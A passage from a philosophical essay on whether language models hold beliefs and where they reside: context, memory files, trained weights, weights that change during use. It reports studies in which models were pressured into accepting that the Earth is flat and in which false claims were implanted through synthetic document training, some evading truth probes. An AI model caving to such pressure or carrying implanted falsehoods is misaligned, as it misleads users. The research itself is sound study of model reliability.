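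The models don't seem to have been learning particular facts from the books. Geng and colleagues took ten of the political questions and hid the sentences most closely related to each one. Grok 4 had changed 90% of these answers after reading the conservative texts, and it still changed 90% when the 200 most relevant sentences were missing. They suggest that the general framing of the text was responsible. This is quite unlike the office move, where the answer depends on one sentence, and may be closer to a change of persona, in which the model adopts an author's outlook.

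### Persuading a model that the Earth is flat

Political opinions may be unusually easy to shift. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) chose five claims with much stronger support: that the Earth is round, that 2 + 2 = 4, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They call a belief "core" if giving it up would force many other beliefs to change, so a belief can be certain without being core. They consider the belief about Madrid the least central of the five, and the belief that Lyon is in France is presumably similar. The belief that a friend still lives in Germany is at the opposite extreme from a core belief, and people drop it as soon as they hear that the friend has moved.

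The researchers denied each claim and pressured the model without offering evidence against the claim. They appealed to friendship and trust, or argued that the model only repeats its training text and so knows nothing. They also used the model's concessions against it and criticised how it argued. They counted the model as giving way if it accepted the false claim or openly suspended judgement.

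All eight models from October 2025 gave way, usually within three to eight turns. Eight newer models, tested in February 2026, were better at resisting appeals to friendship, but the researchers eventually found arguments that moved each of them. In the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Sokol and colleagues reported that three of the newer models held firm on all five claims, with GPT-5.2 doing so in all 65 turns. The later version describes further attacks on how the models argued, which probably explains the difference. The earlier supplement also reports that GPT-5.2, when given a "friendly" personality, said that if forced to give a number for the Moon landings, it would say 50%.

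Sokol and colleagues conclude that these claims were not core beliefs for the models under the conditions tested. People can keep a belief while admitting that they can't answer an argument against it. Few of us could say exactly what is wrong with Zeno's argument that a flying arrow never moves, but we still believe that it moves. When the models gave way, they gave up the claim itself instead of only admitting that they had no answer. The researchers didn't test people in the same conversations, so it is unclear how many would have kept their beliefs.

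The experiment was designed to test whether a model would ever give up a belief, not how often. One failure in five conversations counted as giving it up. The results therefore don't show how likely a user is to talk a model out of believing in evolution, and the chance may be very low.

The models' starting positions also matter, because in each conversation the model first rejected the false claim, often in strong terms. An instance of GPT-4o ended up saying that the Earth is flat, but in a new conversation it would again have started by saying that the Earth is round. Within a single conversation, Gemini 3 Pro agreed that evolution was false, then refused to repeat this and said that it had been trying to go along with the user's framework.

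### What it takes to change an answer

A belief can be stable between conversations in two senses. The model might give the same answer whatever else is in the context, or it might give the same answer whenever the relevant evidence is the same. The belief about the user's office is unstable in the first sense, because different users have offices in different places. But it is presumably stable in the second sense, because if a thousand users each said that their office had moved to Lyon, nearly all the instances would believe them.

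A model's beliefs about well-documented facts are the most stable, in that they start out the same in each conversation and usually change only under heavy pressure or when the model plays a role. Sokol and colleagues cite similar earlier work by Moore and others, who found that models answered reworded questions fairly consistently on simple factual topics but less consistently on controversial ones.

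A language model's estimates about a particular patient depend on the patient's profile, as they should. For a given profile, the estimates are fairly stable, although different chains of reasoning lead to somewhat different numbers.

Moral and political opinions are less stable in both senses, because text that gives no specific reason to change an answer can still change it. A description of a character can have an even stronger effect. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026), two models answered 15 questions about social attitudes as if they were particular Europeans, using descriptions based on real people's survey replies. The descriptions accounted for about 70% of the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with 19% among the real people. Asking again with the same description changed the answers relatively little. So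 answers on immigration or religion can be very predictable from the context even if the model has no settled opinion of its own.

These comparisons are rough because the studies measured different things. A change in 27% of answers about politics can't be compared directly with a single failure in five conversations about the Moon.

### Variation and the number of believers

The amount of variation in a set of answers doesn't settle how many believers gave them, since two doctors can agree about a patient and one doctor can change her mind. But behavioural measures can test what each proposal predicts. Evidence from a different stretch of reasoning is usually less useful than evidence from the same stretch, but it isn't useless. If beliefs about the 70-year-old belonged only to the deployed model, and different reasoning merely added noise to its answers, both kinds of evidence should be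 equally useful. If instances had nothing in common, evidence from a different stretch should be useless. An interpretivist therefore has good reason to ascribe somewhat different beliefs to different instances while expecting those beliefs to be similar.

A defender of the model can again appeal to conditional beliefs by treating the reasoning as further input instead of noise. The 750 answers also fit this description, and more answers from the model would not settle whether conditional beliefs are really beliefs.

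Researchers must also decide which answers to group together before inferring a belief from them. Wilder writes in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that this problem is most acute for personas that behave very differently. If the model is a platform that simulates several agents, two personas can contradict each other without either being incoherent, but if one agent underlies both, the contradictions count against the idea that it has coherent beliefs. Wilder also points out that any behaviour can look rational if one ascribes strange enough beliefs to the believer, so anyone running such a test has to assume something about what a reasonable believer would do.

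It is also hard to tell a changed belief from a masked one. After a model has agreed that the Earth is flat, one could ask it to plan a trip from Santiago to Sydney. If it proposed a direct flight across the South Pacific, that would suggest it was still relying on a round Earth. But a model that was carefully pretending might avoid that route, and the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found suggest that its activations might not distinguish pretence from a changed belief either.

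Smolin and Wilder's method could also compare instances with personas. Researchers could have a model judge kidney cases as a cautious doctor and then, later in the same conversation, as a sceptical statistician. They could then test which better predicts the doctor's decisions, the statistician's answers in that conversation or the doctor's answers about the same patient in a different one. If the doctor's answers did, that would favour grouping answers by persona. If the statistician's did, that would favour grouping them by instance. The result might well differ for questions about the model's own consciousness.

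## Information that moves between context and weights

In the examples so far, the model learned "Lyon is in France" from training and "the user's office is in Lyon" from one user's conversation. But a user can also tell a model about a village that its training text never mentioned, and a developer can train a model on the address of a single office. If standing beliefs belong to the weights and active beliefs belong to conversations, then moving information between them should change the kind of belief it is.

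The news about the office can reach a system in at least four ways. The user can mention it in the chat, as she has done until now. The chatbot can save it in a notes file and insert the notes into her later chats. A developer can train it into the weights. The system can also adjust some of its own weights while it reads her message. In all four cases, she could ask about public holidays in May and find 8 May on the list.

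When she only mentions the move, the instance she is talking to has the belief, and it is a standing belief whenever the conversation is about something else. Chalmers's proposal got only this case in the four-cell grid wrong.

### A memory file and a notebook

Several chatbots, including ChatGPT, can keep notes about a user. Suppose the software writes "The user's office has moved to Lyon" in a file that it puts at the start of the context in every new chat. When she later opens a new chat and asks about holidays in July, a new instance suggests 14 July, although she hasn't mentioned Lyon in that chat.

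It is less clear whether anything believed her office was in Lyon over the weekend, when none of her chats was running. Clark and Chalmers (1998) discuss a human version of this problem in *The Extended Mind*. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful facts in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes to the museum too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers.

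"The Extended Mind" also describes a Twin Otto, who is the same as Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook says 51st Street. The paper argues that Twin Otto believes the museum is on 51st Street. The conversations about Lyon and Leeds are similar, since they run on identical weights and differ only in their text.

The usual objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about the street when he looks it up. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, calls this the "Otto 2-step". The reply is that we could also describe Inga as believing that her memory contains the address and then consulting it. We don't, because the extra belief about her memory explains nothing, and Otto uses his notebook so habitually that one about the notebook explains nothing either.

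The objection is weaker against a simple memory file than against Otto, because Otto has to open his notebook, whereas software puts the file's notes into the context before the model responds. But some systems keep a larger store that the model can read only by writing a search request, and it may answer without searching. Clark and Chalmers say that someone who often answers "I don't know" without checking his notes less clearly has the beliefs recorded there.

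Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's use of his notebook: he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information, he automatically accepts it, and he consciously accepted it when he wrote it down. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary, and it would be hard to apply to a system that may not be conscious. A memory file that the software always inserts into the context has the first two features. Whether the model automatically accepts a note probably depends on the note's content. The model would have little reason to doubt a note about an office, but it might question one that gave the user's age as 300. Clark thinks that mobile access to Google lacks automatic acceptance, and a model's web search presumably lacks it too.

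Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that words in a notebook, unlike brain states, have meaning only by convention. In reply, Clark imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and who read them when needed. We would surely count this as memory. A model with a memory file is quite like these Martians, because its software stores English sentences that the network must process again each time.

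*Whose (Extended) Mind Is It, Anyway?* discusses another worry, that biological memory is active while a notebook is passive. According to the paper, Clark replies that we would count a passive store inside someone's head as part of that person's mind. The worry gives no reason to prefer a language model's weights to the file, because ordinary weights don't reorganise themselves between conversations either.

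The comparison with Otto is imperfect because Otto still exists on Monday, whereas Friday's instance takes no part in Monday's chat. The best candidate for what holds the belief over the weekend is a larger system made up of the deployed model, her file and the software that combines them. This system is ready to use the information as soon as she writes, and each new instance in her chats starts with the belief. The deployed model alone doesn't have the belief, since the same model is also ready to talk to the user in Leeds.

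Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, accepts that Otto's notebook plays much the same role as Inga's memory but concludes that neither is part of the mind. On this view, a mind consists only of occurrent attitudes and experiences. In one argument, from a draft called *The Narrow Mind*, Otto has a twin brother, Ingo, who shares his notebook and trusts every entry in it. If the notebook contains beliefs, the brothers share one and the same belief about the museum, so their minds overlap. Gertler finds this hard to reconcile with the idea that each of us has special access to our own mind.

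Sharing of this kind is normal for language models. If she opens two chats at once, both use the same file, and every conversation uses the same weights. Someone who finds overlapping minds unacceptable could follow Gertler and deny that either store contains beliefs. Less drastically, they could say that the two chats share a note but each has its own belief, as two drivers do after reading the same road sign.

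### Training the office move into the weights

Developers have long known how to move the effect of a prompt into a model's weights. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used a prompt containing 14 sample conversations to make a plain language model behave like a helpful assistant. Because the prompt took up space in every context, they trained the model to behave as if the prompt were there, a method they called context distillation.

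The original model processes the prompt C followed by some text X, while a copy processes X alone. Training adjusts the copy's weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = D( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where p₀ and p_θ are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to the text, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart they are. If L reaches zero, the copy without the prompt behaves exactly like the original with it, and the developers can throw the prompt away.

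If C is "The user's office has moved to Lyon," the copy would learn to put 8 May on the holiday list without being told about the move. But if the company used this copy for everyone, the man in Leeds would get French holidays too, because "the user" is a different person in each conversation. To avoid this, the company could train the model on a sentence that names her, such as "Helen Marsh's office is in Lyon." The deployed model could then have a standing belief about where her office is, much as it has one about which country Lyon is in. But it would still need something in the context to indicate that it was talking to her.

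Alternatively, the company could leave the shared weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights used only in her chats. "The user's office is in Lyon" would then be in the weights without affecting other users' conversations. So information in weights need not be general knowledge.

### How deep an implanted belief goes

A model might learn to repeat that Helen Marsh's office is in Lyon without using it for anything. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested for this with 24 false claims, most of which they implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims included absurd ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, and plausible ones, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025, after the model's training data ended.

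The researchers compared three methods. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For editing, they directly changed particular associations in the weights. For document training, they generated 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, and trained the model on these together with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

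One test was whether the model used the claim in related tasks. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven and allow for hotter ovens when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted and document-trained models generally did this, except with the most absurd claims, but edited models mostly didn't.

The researchers then told a model it had just been trained on something false and asked what it actually believed. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while document-trained models usually kept it unless it was absurd, and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. In a separate experiment with Qwen3 32B, up to 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning made almost no difference.

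Lastly, Slocum and colleagues found that an ordinary truth probe on the model's activations usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, after either prompting or document training. For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to tell them apart, testing each probe on a subject it hadn't been trained on. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but they missed all the document-trained ones about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference doesn't prove disbelief, because the generated documents also have an unusual style.

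Training therefore tends to produce firmer beliefs than prompting does, but a claim can be in the weights without being firmly believed. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The edited models also had their claims in their weights, yet they were worse at using those claims than the prompted models were.

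Prompted claims may also be fragile mainly because they conflict with what the model learned in training, and less because they come from a prompt. The prompt about cakes contradicted everything Llama had learned about baking at 350°F. Nothing in the weights contradicts what a user says about her own office, so a model that disregards her remark has no other answer to give. I expect personal facts like this to survive more pressure than false baking temperatures, but the experiments didn't test them.

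Training is a slow way to pass on a fact. Models usually began to accept the claims they were trained on after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as those trained on varied documents, but made less use of the claim elsewhere. In a chat, a user can state a fact in one sentence, and the model can use it at once to answer questions about holidays, travel or lunch.

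### Context as a small change to the weights

Even without any training, a context can have the same effect as a change to the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove this for a block made of an attention layer followed by a perceptron layer. The perceptron layer begins by multiplying the attention layer's output by a table of weights, W. Let a be the attention output at some token when the sentence about the office is missing, and a′ the output when it is there. With the sentence, the network computes Wa′. It would get the same result without the sentence if W changed by

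ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is its squared length. Because aᵀa equals ‖a‖², (W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a′ − a) = Wa′.

If W, a and a′ are single numbers, say 5, 2 and 3, the network computes 5 × 3 = 15 with the sentence. Without it, a weight of 7.5 gives the same answer, since 7.5 × 2 = 15. The formula gives the required change in weight, 5 × 1 × 2 / 4 = 2.5.

ΔW is the smallest change that produces this match, measured by the sum of its squared entries. It also has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The edit that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also had rank one.

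The proof assumes that a is not zero. The formula above also leaves out the step that adds each layer's output to the residual stream. A longer version includes that step and covers many blocks, but it requires changing a vector as well as the table. Dherin and colleagues checked it on a 10-layer transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships, and the two sets of outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

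This equivalence does not put her remark in the weights. No weight changes, and the equivalent calculation is, in the paper's words, "never performed on the hardware". The required change also differs from token to token, so "May" and "July" need different ones, and working out each one requires the attention output with her remark included. A standing belief should instead be a single lasting thing that helps with many questions. The formula also holds for any weights, even the random ones a network has before training, and a random network has no beliefs about Lyon, with or without her remark.

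Dherin and colleagues also looked for a single fixed weight change that would approximate the context's effect on every query. In a single-layer transformer, a change fitted to 100 sample queries worked well on new ones. If this also worked for offices in a large model, a company could save the change, delete her remark and keep most of its effect. The saved change could much more plausibly be the basis of a standing belief, and would resemble the adapter made for her chats.

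### Weights that change during use

Some experimental systems really do change their weights as they process text. In *Titans* (2025), Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni of Google describe a model with a small memory network inside it. For each token, the system computes a key k and a value v, then adjusts the memory's weights M so that k will bring back v. In the simplest case, M is a table of numbers and the adjustment is

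M ← M − θ(Mk − v)kᵀ

where θ controls the size of the step. *Titans* adds momentum, which carries earlier adjustments forward, and gradual forgetting. If k encodes "office" and v encodes "Lyon", a later query about the office will tend to bring back Lyon.

When M starts at zero, the first step makes it θvkᵀ. Apart from the factor θ, this is what linear attention, a simplified form of attention, adds to its running memory for each token. People usually count that memory among a network's activations. So the same numbers, used in the same way, can be called weights in one system and activations in another.

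Tandon, Dalal and colleagues took a different approach in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025). Their model keeps training on its context by predicting each next token, which compresses the context into some of its weights. With a context of 128,000 tokens, it ran 2.7 times as fast as a model with full attention. But it was much worse at retrieving a single detail, like the location of her office, from a long text.

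Suppose a system of this kind starts every conversation with the same weights and discards any changes to them when the conversation ends. Her belief about the office is stored in weights, but it belongs to her instance and disappears with the conversation. The man in Leeds has his own altered copy. If the company instead merged her changes into everyone's weights, that would be ordinary training, with the same confusion about who "the user" is.

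Systems that change their weights during a conversation make it harder to say what a model is. If a model is an architecture with a particular set of weights, each change produces a new model, and a single conversation might involve thousands. It seems more sensible to identify the model by its starting weights and its rule for changing them, and to treat the changes as part of the conversation's state.

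### Keeping the conversation and switching the model

In the reverse case, the text stays the same and the weights change, as when the company moves her conversation to a different model at turn 20. Beckmann and Butlin think a new mind then takes over, because the new model has to rebuild every internal state from the transcript.

They treat a change of server differently from a change of model. On the new server, the same model rebuilds nearly identical states, so one can say that a single instance continues after an interruption. When the model changes, they expect the topic of the conversation to survive better than something like a plan for a rhyme.

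A defender of threads can reply that a believer persists through the right kind of causal links and doesn't need identical encodings. In Derek Parfit's account of psychological continuity, which Keeling and Street discuss, these links include memories of earlier experiences and persisting beliefs, and they can form overlapping chains. The belief at turn 21 depends, through the transcript, on what she wrote at turn 1.

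The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks a transcript is too weak a connection between runs of a model, and compares it to one doctor taking over from another using clinical notes. Keeling and Street answer that two runs of the same model are more like doctors with identical memories and dispositions. That answer doesn't cover a switch to a different model, although they suggest that a sufficiently similar one, such as a smaller model trained to imitate the first, might work. Their more general answer relies on their view that a character's mind exists in the exchange with the user, and that several models can sustain that exchange.

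Beckmann and Butlin can't entirely reject the transcript as a link, because they accept it when the same model moves to a new server. The disagreement is about how much has to be restored. But Otto's notebook is a problem for the thread view. If a nurse took the notebook and started using it, she would know where the museum was because of what Otto wrote, but she would not be Otto. Information can survive without the person who believed it, so the fact that the conversation still contains the belief about Lyon after the switch doesn't show that the same believer has it.

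### Location or role

The table applies if the company uses the same trained weights for everyone and resets the weights that change during use at the start of each conversation.

| How the system gets the information | What has the belief | After a switch to another model |
|---|---|---|
| She mentions it in the chat | Her instance | The new model gets it from the transcript |
| The software saves it in a file | The model and file together, and each new instance in her chats | The new model gets it from the file |
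| Developers train it in, using her name | The deployed model and its instances | It is lost unless the new model's training included it |
| Some weights change as she writes | Her instance | The new model must process her message again |

In every row, the belief is standing while the conversation is about something else and becomes active when she asks about holidays, regardless of where the information is stored. Storage in weights also doesn't show that a belief is shared, because an adapter or a set of changing weights can serve only one user.

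The division between standing and occurrent beliefs should therefore follow the role that information plays. This is the principle behind Otto's notebook, and it fits Chalmers's 1998 work better than the later suggestion about weights and activations does. Clark and Chalmers hold that information counts as a belief because of what it does, wherever it is. For a language model, the questions are which system can use the information, over what range of questions, and whether that system is using it now.

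The role a piece of information plays in a model is harder to identify than where it is stored. An engineer can open a memory file and find the word "Lyon", but Slocum and colleagues needed a series of tests to find out how far a trained claim affected a model's other answers. Location still matters in practice. If a user asks the company to forget that her office is in Lyon, it can delete a note in a moment, but removing the same fact from trained weights may require retraining the model.
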